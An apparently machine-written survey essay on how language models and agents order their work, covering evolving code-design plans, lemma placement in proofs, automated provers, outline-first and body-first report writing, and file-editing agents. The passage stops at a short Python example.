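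In *EVOCODEAGENT* (Zhao, Zhang and Liu, 2026), the design keeps changing during coding. The system receives design documents, writes a skeleton and predicts which files will depend on each other. As it writes the code, it records the actual dependencies and updates its plan. It uses the updated plan to choose which existing files to show the model before writing or revising the next one.

Both groups tested their systems without these changes to the design. The table shows the share of tests passed, with Repo0 using GPT-5 mini and EvoCodeAgent using GPT-5.

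| System and task | Full system | Without changes to the design |
|---|---|---|
| Repo0, requests | 51.0% | 42.5% |
| Repo0, statsmodels | 85.5% | 73.5% |
| Repo0, django | 74.4% | 61.0% |
| EvoCodeAgent, 18 projects | 27.7% | 21.1% |

The benefit for Repo0 is less certain than it appears from the table. In another comparison on statsmodels, Chen and colleagues report 81.9% for a version that kept its initial design, which reduces the difference from 12 points to less than 4. How a system revises its design also matters. When the model could restructure components freely, without the cohesion measure, it tended to split them too much, and results got worse after the first round.

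Zhao and colleagues attribute most of EvoCodeAgent's improvement to better selection of relevant code, not to a better initial design. The updated plan let the system show the model about a third of the average project at a time. Other parts of the system contributed more than the changes to the design. EvoCodeAgent passed 17.2% of the tests without its memory of earlier repairs and 10.9% without its tools for retrieving information and checking the work.

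## Proofs that state their lemmas before the reason for them

A lemma at the top of a proof, like a function signature, commits the writer to something that later text relies on. A later step fails if the lemma is too weak, while a lemma that is too strong may be false or much harder to prove than necessary. Mathematicians often learn how strong a lemma has to be by attempting the later step, and then put the finished lemma above it.

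This happens even in very short proofs. Suppose a textbook proves that x² gets as close to 4 as anyone likes when x is close enough to 2. For every positive number ε, the author has to give a distance δ such that x² is within ε of 4 whenever x is within δ of 2. The proof typically begins "Let δ be the smaller of 1 and ε/5", and the reason for the 5 appears only further down:

|x² − 4| = |x + 2| · |x − 2| ≤ 5 · |x − 2| < 5δ ≤ ε

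A standard proof that x² is continuous at 2 begins by letting δ be the smaller of 1 and ε/5. The 5 is there because x is within 1 of 2, so x + 2 is less than 5. The author worked out this bound first and then filled in the 5 at the top. A model that writes the proof in one pass, without hidden reasoning, has to choose the number before it has written the calculation. If it guesses 4, because 2 + 2 = 4, the proof fails, because for small ε some values of x within ε/4 of 2 have squares more than ε away from 4. A guess of 100 would work, but readers would wonder where it came from. This proof appears many times in the training data of current models, so they can write the 5 from memory, but they can't do this for a new theorem.

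### Lemmas from nowhere

The philosopher Imre Lakatos attacked what he called the deductivist style of presenting mathematics in *The Deductivist versus the Heuristic Approach* (1976), an appendix to a book on how mathematicians discover proofs. A text in this style opens with axioms, definitions and lemmas, continues with carefully worded theorems and ends with their proofs. Lakatos complained that the style "hides the struggle, hides the adventure". Some of the definitions look artificial because they grew out of the proof. An author may have added an odd condition only after someone found a counterexample, but the text doesn't mention it. A student who asks how the lemmas can come before the proof seems immature.

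The mathematician Timothy Gowers is trying to collect motivated proofs, which *Towards a database of motivated proofs* (Gowers, 2026) defines as presentations that make clear where the ideas come from. Much of the literature doesn't make this clear, because it states lemmas long before showing what they are for. Gowers considers this a problem both for people learning to do research and for AI systems that train on the literature. The blog post *Creating a database of motivated proofs* (2025) announced the project as a public collaboration. By March 2026, Gowers's group had a working prototype of a platform where people can enter proofs in the required format, though it still lacked many features.

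To keep out steps that seem to come from nowhere, the group needs rules about which steps a proof may take. One rule in Gowers (2022), *What library reasoning is acceptable in a motivated proof?*, is that people may substitute only expressions that are already in the problem or that earlier permitted moves have produced. "Let δ be the smaller of 1 and ε/5" breaks this rule. The group's page *Examples of motivated proofs* explains that such an expression has to emerge as the solution to a simpler problem. A motivated version of the proof would leave δ open, work out that |x + 2| stays below 5, and only then choose δ.

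A proof can also introduce a known theorem without explaining why. Gowers illustrates this with the Baire category theorem, which can show that a single point satisfies infinitely many conditions at once. An author may announce the theorem without warning and then find that it fits the problem perfectly, or may make a series of apparently aimless deductions that turn out to be what the theorem requires. Both versions leave out the search that led to the theorem. In a motivated proof, the author would first identify a feature the problem ought to have and then look for a result that provides it. Gowers doesn't have a complete criterion for what counts as motivated, and suspects that the rules will have to allow a little trial and error, because sometimes a step is clearly useful only after the next one.

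### The case for putting lemmas first

Stating lemmas first makes a proof easier to check. A reader can go through it once from top to bottom and accept each statement based on what comes before it. If a theorem relied on a lemma several pages later, the reader would have to assume the lemma, then check that its proof didn't use the theorem.

Proof assistants, programs that check proofs written in a formal language, require lemmas to come before the theorems that use them. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a theorem can use only results that appear earlier in the file or in an imported library. A sentence above a lemma, such as "we will need a bound on x + 2", would give readers the reason for it without changing the order. The published proofs that models are trained on often lack such a sentence.

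### Training on proofs in different orders

An, Imani and colleagues (2024), in *Next-Token Prediction Task Assumes Optimal Data Ordering for LLM Training*, tested whether the order of a proof affects how well models learn from it. Their introductory example asks whether x² + 4x + 5 is always positive. The usual proof has three steps:

1. Rewrite the expression as x² + 4x + 4 + 1.
2. Rewrite that as (x + 2)² + 1.
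3. Use the fact that a square is never negative.

Splitting the 5 into 4 + 1 seems arbitrary until the reader knows that the author wants a square. An and colleagues would reverse the steps so that the fact about squares comes first and leads to the other two. They call an order intuitively sequential when everything that helps someone find a step appears before that step.

Lakatos complained about lemmas that come first, but the usual proof in this example puts the lemma last. The difficulty is the same, because in both cases the reader meets a preparatory step before learning the reason for it.

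An and colleagues propose two causes for the harm. Suppose a text puts step A before steps B and C, although B and C would help someone find A. First, the model has to learn to predict A without B and C, which is a harder task, much as it is when a product comes before its prime factors. Second, the model learns to predict B and C with A already in its context, so it may learn to rely on A even though B and C don't depend on it.

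For their main experiment, they had models multiply two four-digit numbers and prove the answer in eight steps. They used three orders:

| Order | What follows the problem |
|---|---|
| Sequential | The steps in their normal order, then the answer |
| Partly reversed | The steps in reverse, then the answer |
| Fully reversed | The answer, then the steps in reverse |

They trained Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B and a randomly initialized Gemma model on each of the three orders, making nine models in all. The models trained on sequential proofs learned much faster than the others. Those trained on partly reversed proofs got a few test problems right, all in the second half of training, and those trained on fully reversed proofs got none right. The randomly initialized Gemma model showed the same pattern, so the other models' earlier training on normally ordered text can't be the main explanation.

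The evidence for the two causes is less clear. An and colleagues take the complete failure of the fully reversed models as a sign that models don't look forward in training. But these models also had to give the product without showing any working in the test, which would be hard however they had learned. To separate the two effects, the researchers gave the other models all the correct steps and asked only for the answer. The sequential models still did better, but their last step, a simple sum, came right before the answer. In the partly reversed proofs, that sum came first and seven other steps separated it from the answer, so the distance may explain some of the gap.

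To test for false dependencies, An and colleagues looked at a step that depends only on the problem, splitting a number into its digits, such as 2,198 into 2 × 1,000 + 1 × 100 + 9 × 10 + 8. The sequential models based on pre-trained ones had almost mastered this step after 2,500 training steps, while the fully reversed models took much longer, which fits the proposed cause. In the reversed training texts, the line before this step contains the same digits, so copying them from that line always works. Copying fails only when the model has written that line itself and got it wrong.

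The other experiment used theorems in propositional logic, which deals with statements joined by "and", "or" and "implies". Their proofs were written in Lean and consisted of three to five tactics, commands that change what remains to be proved. An and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 20,000 theorems and tested it on 1,000 others. They report the advantage of the normal order over the reversed one as 11% in the abstract and 20% in the results. The 20% is based on whether the tactics prove the theorem. The 11% probably comes from a stricter measure that also requires the model to write every intermediate state correctly, though they don't confirm this.

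### Whether reversed proofs resemble published ones

Published proofs rarely look like these reversed ones. A textbook lemma may be hard to think of, but it seldom contains the result of a long calculation. A reversed proof for 2,198 × 1,589 opens with 3,336,900 + 155,722, which is one addition away from the answer, so the model has to do almost the whole multiplication before it writes the first line. Similarly, it would have to add up thousands of rows before stating a percentage in an abstract.

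The logic proofs are a somewhat better comparison. *Can Large Language Models Learn Formal Logic?* (2025) distinguishes two ways to construct a proof. Forward construction derives facts from the assumptions until it reaches the goal, while goal-directed construction starts from the goal and breaks it into smaller goals. Lean tactics usually work from the goal, while textbook proofs often go forwards, so reversing a Lean proof brings it closer to textbook order, with the small closing steps first.

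However, the reversal changes the order of a proof much more than a textbook does. A textbook author moves a few lemmas to the front and then proves each of them in a normal order. In a reversed Lean proof, every step comes before the step that prepared for it, and the first command may refer to an assumption that the proof doesn't name until several lines later. The 11% gap is therefore probably larger than what models lose by learning from textbooks. A fairer test would move only the lemmas, either to the top or to the point where the proof needs them.

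An and colleagues also looked for the problem in a textbook, Gerald Folland's *Real Analysis*. The first two chapters contain 57 theorems with nontrivial proofs, and they report that 17.3% of these proofs introduce the crucial idea too late. Their appendix lists nine such cases, which is 15.8% of 57. Nine is 17.3% of 52, so one of the numbers seems to be wrong.

The choice of cases matters more than this small discrepancy. An and colleagues judged for themselves which idea a reader would naturally have first. Five of the nine proofs end by applying one of two standard convergence theorems, which let an author swap a limit and an integral. For four of those five, the researchers say the reader's first instinct should be to use the theorem. A reader with that instinct would see where the earlier steps were going, so the order would do little harm. The order would be a bigger obstacle for a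 beginner, and perhaps for a model early in its training.

### Later experiments on order

Later studies have tested related questions but haven't repeated this comparison on published proofs. *Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation* (2025) describes a method that searches for a good order automatically. Each sequence had 36 values to arrange, from four quantities changing over nine steps. For one task, the method found orders that ran roughly from the earliest values to the latest, and models retrained on them reached 100% accuracy. For a harder task, the best orders it found led to accuracies of only 60% and 69%, so a good order, though it may be necessary for such tasks, isn't always enough.

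*Certify What You Plant* (2026) reports mixed results for small models that had to decide whether a statement follows from given facts, contradicts them or does neither. Training them to write a proof after the verdict left accuracy unchanged. Writing the proof before the verdict raised accuracy by 3 percentage points on one group of tests and lowered it by 7 on another. In the tests where accuracy fell, the last line of a proof was equally likely to state the claim whether the claim was true or false, so finishing the proof didn't reveal the verdict.

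Cleaning up proofs doesn't always make them worse to learn from. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) shortened model-written Lean proofs by 42% on average, and a model trained on the short versions scored slightly higher on a standard set of problems than one trained on the originals. Shortening a proof removes detours, which is part of what Lakatos objected to, but a machine's detours may be mostly clutter.

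### Provers that find lemmas before presenting them

Automated provers produce finished proofs in the order Lean requires, with the lemmas above the theorem. They often find those lemmas in a different order and can discard any that fail.

| System | Order of work |
|---|---|
| Seed-Prover, most thorough setting | Thousands of conjectures, proofs of some of them, main theorem |
| Aristotle | Informal proof, list of lemmas, formal statements, proofs of the lemmas, main theorem |
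| ProofCompass | Failed attempts, selected lemmas, main theorem with the lemmas assumed, proofs of the lemmas |

*Seed-Prover* (2025) describes a system from ByteDance that writes separate lemmas before the main theorem. Earlier provers wrote a single theorem and put any intermediate results inside its proof. In the paper's toy example, the system proves 1 + 2 = 3 by first stating two lemmas, 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + (1 + 1) = 3, and then combining them. Training penalizes the system if it doesn't write lemmas first.

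The system can state its lemmas first without having to keep them, which can reduce the trouble this order causes. It reasons at length before it answers, and Lean checks each lemma separately. If a lemma is sound but the rest of the attempt fails, the system can use the lemma in another attempt. It keeps these lemmas in a pool, along with each one's proof, difficulty and the lemmas it depends on.

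On the hardest problems, Seed-Prover starts with a pool of about 5,000 conjectures. Part of the system generates them in batches of 10 to 50 without committing to any strategy. For a problem about an unknown function, it might propose that the function always increases, or that it never takes the same value twice. The system then tries to prove or disprove every conjecture. After several days it has proved a few thousand facts. It removes the irrelevant ones and those with very short proofs, then uses a few hundred of the best to try to prove the main theorem. The developers found that the lemmas it seldom managed to prove were often crucial to the final proof.

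With a separate program for geometry, Seed-Prover solved four of the six problems before the deadline at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and a fifth afterwards. It also proved 331 of the 657 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of university contest problems, while the best earlier system proved 86. It proved 201 of them on its quickest setting alone. The next setting adds a second loop that works on lemmas the system has stated but not yet proved, but it also uses much more computation, so the extra 130 proofs don't measure the effect of the lemmas alone.

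Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, uses a language model to write an informal proof before it decides on any lemmas (*Aristotle*, 2025). The model then restructures the proof as a series of lemmas, each with a very short proof, and translates their statements into Lean. Lean reports errors in the statements, and the model corrects them. A search program then tries to prove the lemmas and then the theorem. If it fails, the model keeps the proved lemmas and adds new ones, either to break the argument into smaller steps or to try another strategy.

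The informal proof doesn't have to be right. For one Olympiad problem, it confused sequences that always decrease with sequences that decrease at some point, and Aristotle fixed the mistake while translating the argument into Lean. Aristotle gave formal proofs for five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems. Harmonic says that using the lemmas worked better than using the search program alone, but gives no figures for the difference.

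Aristotle's finished proofs can also leave out where their ideas came from. For a problem about a two-player game, Aristotle defined the function f(k) = k√2 / (2k − 1), which isn't in the problem but turned out to be central to the proof. It also replaced a calculus-based proof of one lemma with a more direct one. After a search, the system simplifies its proofs and drops unnecessary steps, as a human author might.

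*ProofCompass* (Wischermann, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) departs furthest from presentation order. It uses a general language model to guide a smaller prover, without training either. The general model writes an informal proof, and the prover makes up to 16 attempts to turn it into Lean. If all fail, the system collects the intermediate claims from these attempts, and the general model picks at most five. The prover then tries to prove the main theorem with these claims as assumptions. The system tries to prove the claims themselves only if this works.

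One of the problems is to show that x⁵ never equals y² + 4 for whole numbers x and y. The first lemma is that x⁵ leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 10 when divided by 11, and the second is that y² + 4 leaves 2, 4, 5, 7, 8 or 9. No remainder is on both lists, so x⁵ and y² + 4 can't be equal. A reader who sees the lemmas first won't know why the proof divides by 11. The system assumes the lemmas and proves the theorem first, to check that the lemmas are worth proving.

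With 128 attempts per problem, ProofCompass solved 55.3% of a standard test set. The prover alone solved 51.6% with the same number of attempts and 54.9% with 3,200. Guidance from lemmas alone gave 53.3%, and from informal proofs alone, 52.9%. These differences are small, and the prover's own score varied by about half a percentage point between runs. The prover needed 12 attempts on average to complete a proof when the lemmas came from its own failed attempts, compared with 17 when the general model wrote them. The researchers think the prover can use lemmas more easily when they are written in its own style.

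### Lemmas that go unused

A prover that proposes lemmas early will propose many it doesn't need. Seed-Prover's developers don't say how many lemmas end up in its final proofs, but most of its conjectures never reach the last stage. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) compares early and late lemmas. Its system, LemmaNet, proves that programs meet their specifications. It derives some lemmas from the program before attempting the proof, and others during the attempt, in response to feedback from the proof assistant. Successful proofs directly used only a small fraction of the early lemmas. The system found fewer lemmas during the attempt, but these were often immediately useful.

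Overall, the proofs used early lemmas more often than late ones, so early lemmas have some value. A computer can prove hundreds of lemmas and ignore most of them, and Lean or a similar program ensures that the unused ones do no harm. But a model writing a proof for people in one pass can't delete the lemmas it turns out not to need, so readers see them all.

People also write lemmas while they work on a proof. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Proof Refinement with LLM-Guided Strategy Selection*, examined the saved histories of 14 projects in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. Of the human proofs in their benchmark, 23.2% used at least one lemma or other declaration that first appeared in the same saved change as the proof. The histories don't show whether the author wrote the proof or the declaration first within that change. Benchmarks that hide only the proof of a theorem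 leave such lemmas in place, so a model gets help that the author may not have had at the start. Lu and colleagues therefore hid everything that was new in the same change, an average of 60 lemmas and theorems per task.

In one example, an unfinished proof points to the lemma it needs. The prover has n + 1 ≤ m + 1 and could finish with n ≤ m, but the library contains only the converse rule, that n ≤ m implies n + 1 ≤ m + 1. The missing lemma, that n + 1 ≤ m + 1 implies n ≤ m, is now almost obvious, and the prover can add it above the theorem. It would have been much harder to foresee before starting the proof.

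Lu and colleagues' system, Adapt, chooses after each failure whether to propose new lemmas, search for existing ones or try again. With GPT-4o, it proved 651 of 1,720 theorems, and 590 when it couldn't propose lemmas. The researchers examined 100 of its failures. In 14, it never tried to propose a lemma although the proof needed one. In 15, it proposed only trivial lemmas or couldn't prove the ones it proposed. In another 9, the prompt contained the right lemmas or theorems but the model didn't use them.

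Some newer systems look for lemmas without starting from a particular theorem. *MathlibLemma* (2026) describes one that searches for folklore lemmas missing from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. These are routine facts that mathematicians take for granted. People and models tend to discover such gaps in the middle of a proof, when the idea is clear but proving the missing fact would take many tedious steps.

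The method in *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures (Extended Version)* (2026) selects lemmas last, after generating many proofs and looking for parts that recur. If the same ten-line argument appears in six proofs, it takes up 60 lines. As a lemma, it takes ten lines plus one line in each proof that cites it, or 16. The method treats a statement as a valuable lemma if it shortens existing proofs in this way. Together with another new technique, the method produced proofs of 180 further theorems.

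## Planning or drafting first, then writing the front matter

A system that writes prose can write the abstract after other text and still place it first, just as a theorem prover can find lemmas late and print them above the theorem. The system can plan the paper before writing it, write the body before the abstract, or write a whole draft and then a clean copy. An ordinary left-to-right model can do all of this, because the only change is how much text already exists when it reaches the abstract.

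### Three procedures and what they cost

Outline-first generation has two steps:

1. The model writes a list of headings, with a note on what each section will contain.
2. With this outline in its context, it writes the paper from the title to the last line.

Body-first generation has three:

1. The model writes the methods, results and discussion.
2. With these in its context, it writes the introduction, then the abstract and title.
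3. A program moves the front matter to the top.

A model that reasons before it answers can also use its hidden reasoning for a draft:

1. In hidden reasoning, the model writes the body without an abstract.
2. It checks the draft against the data and corrects it.
3. In the visible answer, it writes the abstract from the draft, then a clean copy of the body.

Suppose the ecologist's paper is 6,000 tokens long, including a 300-token abstract, and an outline takes another 300.

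| Procedure | What the model can use for the abstract | Tokens it writes |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | The request and the data | 6,000 |
| Outline first | The same, plus the outline | 6,300 |
| Body first | The same as in one pass, plus the finished body | 6,000 |
| Hidden draft | The same as in one pass, plus a draft of the body | 11,700 |

If a system asks for the abstract in a separate request, the model also has to read the 5,700 tokens of the body again. Reading usually costs less than writing, but it adds up when a system makes a separate request for every section. With n sections of s tokens each, the model rereads

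s · n(n − 1) / 2

tokens of earlier text. For six sections of 950 tokens, that is 14,250 tokens, more than twice the length of the paper.

An outline helps with structure. For example, a model writing up a bumblebee survey is unlikely to announce five sections if its outline lists four, or to leave the mown field out of the abstract if the outline includes it. But the model also commits to claims early when it writes an outline. If it wrongly notes "more bumblebees at all four sites" before checking the counts closely, it may repeat the mistake in both the abstract and the results. A system that writes the outline in a separate pass can correct it before writing any text that depends on it.

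Writing the body first lets the model copy the 18% from the results into the abstract. It also keeps a wrong abstract out of the context while the model adds up the counts. But an error in the results will still reach the abstract, and the introduction may define a term that the methods section already defines.

A hidden draft has the same advantages, as long as it leaves out the abstract. If the draft starts with an abstract, the model still has to guess the figures, and the results it drafts may then agree with the guess. When writing the clean copy, the model might also mention a finding in the abstract and then leave it out of the body, when it can no longer change the abstract.

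### Outlines fixed before the writing starts

Two systems from 2024, STORM and LongWriter, plan a text before writing it. STORM writes Wikipedia-style articles, and LongWriter aims at texts of more than 10,000 words. According to *WebWeaver* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025), STORM searches for information, makes an outline from what it finds and then writes the sections in parallel, while LongWriter makes a plan and writes from it. In both, the outline stays fixed during the writing.

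A fixed outline doesn't guarantee a better report. In *ScaffoldAgent*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested STORM on DeepResearch Bench, which has 100 demanding research tasks and uses a model to score each report for qualities such as insight and readability. STORM running on Qwen3-32B scored 32.8, while the same model with a plain prompt scored 39.5. On a second benchmark, STORM scored 57.5 overall and the plain prompt 58.4. STORM scored 81.5 for supporting its claims but 31.0 for clarity, while the plain prompt, which involved no searching, scored 0 for support and 70.4 for clarity. Neither benchmark asks for encyclopedia articles, which STORM was designed to write, so its poor results may have little to do with its outlines.

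### Outlines that change as material comes in

Later systems revise the outline while they work. In WebWeaver, a planner alternates between searching the web and rewriting the outline, and links each section to the evidence it has stored. A writer then goes through the sections in order, retrieving only the evidence linked to each one. On DeepResearch Bench, outlines averaged almost 4,900 tokens and reports about 26,000. The writer still starts at the beginning, but an outline of that length is close to a short draft. *Mind2Report* (2026) describes a similar system for business reports. The system keeps searching until the evidence for a section passes a set of checks or the search reaches its limit.

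Li and colleagues measured the effect of revising the outline on tasks where the planner had completed three rounds of outlining. The writer produced a report from each round's outline. Between the first and third rounds, the score for comprehensiveness rose from 48.9 to 50.8 and the score for insight from 46.3 to 48.4. The writing method stayed the same, but the later outlines were also based on more searching, so some of the improvement may come from better evidence rather than a better plan.

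Another of their experiments suggests that giving a model more text isn't always better. When the writer received all the stored evidence at once, its insight score was 42.7 and its citation accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 50.0 and 93.4% when it received only the evidence for the current section. A system can't narrow its context in the same way for an abstract, which needs material from the whole paper. But a very long body might be easier to summarise from a list of its main findings.

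*AgentCPM-Report* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises its outline based on its own draft. It starts with only the top-level headings, writes a full draft and reads it to find the section that most needs more depth. It then divides that section into subsections, searches for material and writes the new subsections. It repeats this until it judges the report complete. With the same large Qwen model, this method scored 50.7 on DeepResearch Bench, compared with 49.9 for a detailed outline fixed in advance. The largest reported gain was 1.2 points, for insight.

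The developers also made a smaller model, trained for the system, expand its report a set number of times, from 0 to 15. Quality rose until about the ninth expansion and then levelled off. The system mainly adds text and has no separate step for rewriting an introduction, so the introduction from the first draft could miss findings in subsections added later.

ScaffoldAgent can also merge overlapping sections and rewrite the plan for weak ones. After each change, it writes a trial version of the affected part and scores it for supported claims, coverage of the planned content and repetition. It combines this with scores for the new evidence and the structure of the outline. To pick the next section to work on, it calculates a priority for each one:

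priority = −(average past score) + c · √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of times the system has worked on the section, N is the total for all sections, and c is a constant. Suppose N is 10 and c is 0.5. A section the system has worked on four times, with an average score of 0.6, has a priority of −0.22. A section it has worked on once, with a score of 0.8, has a priority of −0.04, so the system works on that section first, even though it has scored higher so far.

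Yang and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, using DeepSeek-V3.2:

| Version | Report quality | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 48.3 | 62.2% |
| Without merging sections | 44.7 | 57.8% |
| Without rewriting weak plans | 43.1 | 58.1% |
| Only adding sections | 41.7 | 59.3% |
| Without the trial-writing score | 43.6 | 50.8% |

The last row is the best evidence here that drafting improves a plan. Without that score, the system could judge an outline only by its evidence and structure, and both measures in the table fell. When the system could only add sections, some outlines kept growing until the budget ran out. Other methods cite sources more reliably than the full system. In the same tests, WebWeaver's citation accuracy was 88.4%, although its reports scored lower for quality.

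### Revising a whole draft

In *Deep Researcher with Test-Time Diffusion* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a system from Google writes a complete report before it has searched for anything. The first draft comes mostly from what the model learned in training, so parts of it will be wrong. The system then improves it in a loop:

1. It compares the draft with the research plan and asks a question about something missing or doubtful.
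2. It searches the web and writes a short answer.
3. It revises the whole draft using the answers so far.
4. It repeats these steps up to 20 times, then writes the final report from everything it has collected.

By the last step, the model has a plan, a set of answers and a much-revised draft, so the opening can be accurate even though the model writes it first. This is the hidden-draft procedure on a larger scale, with the drafts written in separate requests.

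Han and colleagues built their system in stages and had a model compare the system's reports with those of OpenAI's Deep Research, a commercial product. The table shows how often the model preferred their system's reports on two sets of questions.

| Version | General questions | Business questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, search, then write | 39.4% | 24.5% |
| The same, with several attempts at each step | 60.9% | 59.8% |
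| The same, also revising a draft throughout | 69.1% | 74.5% |

The second version makes several attempts at each intermediate result, such as the plan or an answer, then criticises, revises and merges them. This adds work without changing the order, and it raised the win rates by 21.5 and 35.3 percentage points. Adding the evolving draft raised them by a further 8.2 and 14.7 points. The draft seems to help partly by exposing gaps, since the system with a draft generated more questions about material it had not already covered.

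### Abstracts written from finished papers

Body-first generation is the simplest of the three procedures, and one large experiment tested how readers respond to the abstracts it produces. For *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026) chose 45 computer science papers published in 2024. They had GPT-4o copy about 1,000 words of important sentences from each paper, excluding the abstract, and checked the excerpts by hand. GPT-4o then wrote a new 150- to 200-word abstract from each excerpt.

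The researchers recruited 300 people with a background in computer science to act as authors, and excluded three from the analysis because of faulty responses. Each participant edited three abstracts for an imaginary conference, with the excerpts beside them. Participants received either the original abstracts or ones by GPT-4o, and the researchers told only half of the groups which kind they had. Participants earned $15, plus another $15 if a randomly chosen abstract of theirs won over at least two of its three reviewers.

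The 159 reviewers saw each edited abstract next to the original and didn't know where the edited one came from. They rated how well it represented the research on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 meant the two were equally good. A score above 50 counted as a vote to accept. The table also shows the average number of single-character changes between the abstract a participant received and the edited version.

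| Starting abstract | Participants knew the source | Characters changed | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 310 | 73.0% |
| Original | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o | No | 245 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 211 | 77.3% |

Reviewers accepted about as many abstracts edited from GPT-4o drafts as abstracts edited from the papers' originals, and the GPT-4o drafts needed somewhat less editing. Acceptance rose from 70.6% to 77.3% among participants who knew they were editing a model's text, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.081). People with doctorates, however, changed GPT-4o's abstracts more than the originals.

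The scoring makes the acceptance rates hard to interpret. If a participant had left an original abstract unchanged, the reviewers would have compared two identical texts, and the natural score of 50 would have counted as a rejection. An abstract therefore had to seem better than the published one to be accepted. This may also help explain why abstracts with more edits did better.

The experiment doesn't show that writing the abstract last makes it more accurate, since Hazra and colleagues had no comparison group of abstracts that a model wrote before the paper. The reviewers compared two abstracts with each other rather than with the paper, so they could have missed a wrong figure. The excerpts could also include sentences from the introduction, which already summarised the paper's contributions. In the researchers' sample excerpt, every sentence shown comes from the paper's first page. GPT-4o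 may therefore have been condensing one piece of front matter into another.

### Whether models draft in hidden reasoning

A reasoning model could write the body of a paper in its hidden reasoning whenever someone asks for one, but there is little direct evidence that models do. *R2-Write* (2026) reports that reasoning brings only modest gains in open-ended writing. To find out why, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort passages of reasoning by Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, on writing tasks and maths problems, into five types and judge which passages had helped. Sorting passages by type doesn't reveal whether a model wrote a complete draft, and neither do the modest gains, because a general score for writing quality may hardly change when an abstract gets a figure right.

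The length of a model's hidden reasoning can show that it did not write a full draft first. A model that writes 500 hidden tokens before a 6,000-token paper may have planned the paper, but it has not drafted the whole thing. For a 26,000-token report like those WebWeaver writes, a full hidden draft would roughly double the number of tokens the model generates.

Most front matter doesn't need a full draft first. In the hedgerow abstract, the risky parts are the 18% figure and the count of three sites out of four. The model can work these out in a hundred or so hidden tokens and then write the paper in the usual order. This works for facts that the model can predict it will need. A full draft also provides facts that emerge only during the writing, such as a limitation that first comes up in the discussion.

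### A workflow trained into a single pass

A model can learn in training to produce a better first version, instead of planning and revising each time. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Academic Writing Workflows for Introduction Generation via Struct-Aware Policy Learning*, trained a model this way to write the introductions of research papers. Their method, StructPO, divides an introduction into background, problem, method and contributions. For each part, the model writes a short outline and then the text, separated by special markers. It therefore plans the contributions only after writing the other three parts, and each outline commits it to only a few sentences.

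During training, the model writes a draft of all four parts and then a revision. A scoring program compares each part with the published introduction and checks its length and whether its sentences belong there. The method also lowers the reward for a draft when the revision improves on it:

penalty = η · max(0, revision score − draft score) / σ

Here η sets the strength of the penalty, and σ measures how much the scores for that part vary between attempts. If the model's draft of the background scores 0.6 and its revision scores 0.8, the gap of 0.2 counts against the draft. If the revision scores 0.5 instead, there is no penalty. The model thus learns to write the better version in its first draft, and in later use it writes no revision.

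Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,176 papers from a 2025 conference. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, introductions from StructPO scored 0.99 out of 1 for structure, compared with 0.81 when a model revised its draft without this training. AutoSurvey, a multi-stage system, scored 0.73 and used about 19,500 tokens on prompts and intermediate steps for each introduction, while StructPO used about 5,000.

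The penalty contributed little, adding 0.5 points on a combined score of roughly 0 to 110. The model scored 75.8 after learning from examples alone, 83.4 after ordinary reinforcement learning, 84.2 with StructPO without the penalty, and 84.7 with the full method. The structure score is biased towards StructPO because the training rewarded the model for the same property. In a blind comparison of 30 papers, three researchers preferred a larger StructPO model to GPT-5.1 in 16 cases, close to an even split.

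The task in StructPO is also easier than writing an introduction from scratch. The model received the paper's title, abstract and experimental details, so the main findings were already settled. StructPO shows that training can replace some of the planning and revision done at the time of writing, but not that a model can write a reliable opening for a paper whose results it has yet to work out.

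### Extra work or a better order

A system that plans, drafts and revises usually takes more computation than one that writes straight through, and extra computation can improve a text whatever order its parts are written in. Suppose a one-pass system scores 46 and a system that drafts first scores 50 with twice the computation. If the one-pass system scored 49 after writing two papers and keeping the better one, only one of the four points would come from drafting first.

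None of the main comparisons holds total computation equal:

| Comparison | Difference in computation |
|---|---|
| WebWeaver's first and third outlines | More searching behind the third |
| AgentCPM-Report's fixed outline and growing draft | Extra searching and writing with each expansion |
| ScaffoldAgent with and without merging and rewriting | Varied, and some of the restricted runs used up the whole budget |
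| Google's system with a draft after 9 steps, and without one after 20 | Fewer searches with the draft, but a revision at every step |
| StructPO and AutoSurvey | About a quarter of the tokens in use, but special training beforehand |

Some of these differences are evidence against the explanation that more effort produces better text. ScaffoldAgent's restricted version scored worst even though it sometimes used all the resources it was allowed. Google's system won 4.2 percentage points more often after 9 steps with a draft than after 20 steps without one, which is the closest any of these studies comes to a matched test.

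Han and colleagues also plotted win rates against running time and concluded that their two additions bring more improvement per unit of time. But their time axis is logarithmic, so the step from 100 to 1,000 seconds takes up as much space as the step from 10 to 100, and a steeper line doesn't mean more improvement for each extra second.

Body-first generation would be the easiest procedure to test fairly. The same model could write the abstract first in some runs and last in others, and every run would take about 6,000 tokens, with no outline, second draft or further searching. A consistent difference in accuracy between the two sets of abstracts would then be hard to explain by anything except the order.

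## Agents that edit files instead of writing them in one pass

Body-first generation requires deciding before any writing which parts to leave until last, but an agent can decide as it goes. An agent is a language model connected to a program that carries out the model's commands, such as reading, changing or running a file, and adds each result to the model's context. The model still generates its tokens from left to right and can't take any of them back, but the tokens now include commands, and a later command can change the first line of a file. The model can therefore compose the parts of a file in a different order from the one in which they are presented.

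*System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces the instructions for one such editing command. The model must first read the file, then give the file's name, a passage to replace, and the replacement. The passage must match the file exactly, including indentation, and occur only once, unless the model asks to replace every occurrence.

### A session with one forgotten import

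Suppose the ecologist has a script called `counts.py` that prints her totals:

```python
import pandas as pd

counts = pd.read_csv("counts.csv")
print(counts[["narrow", "wide"]].sum())
```

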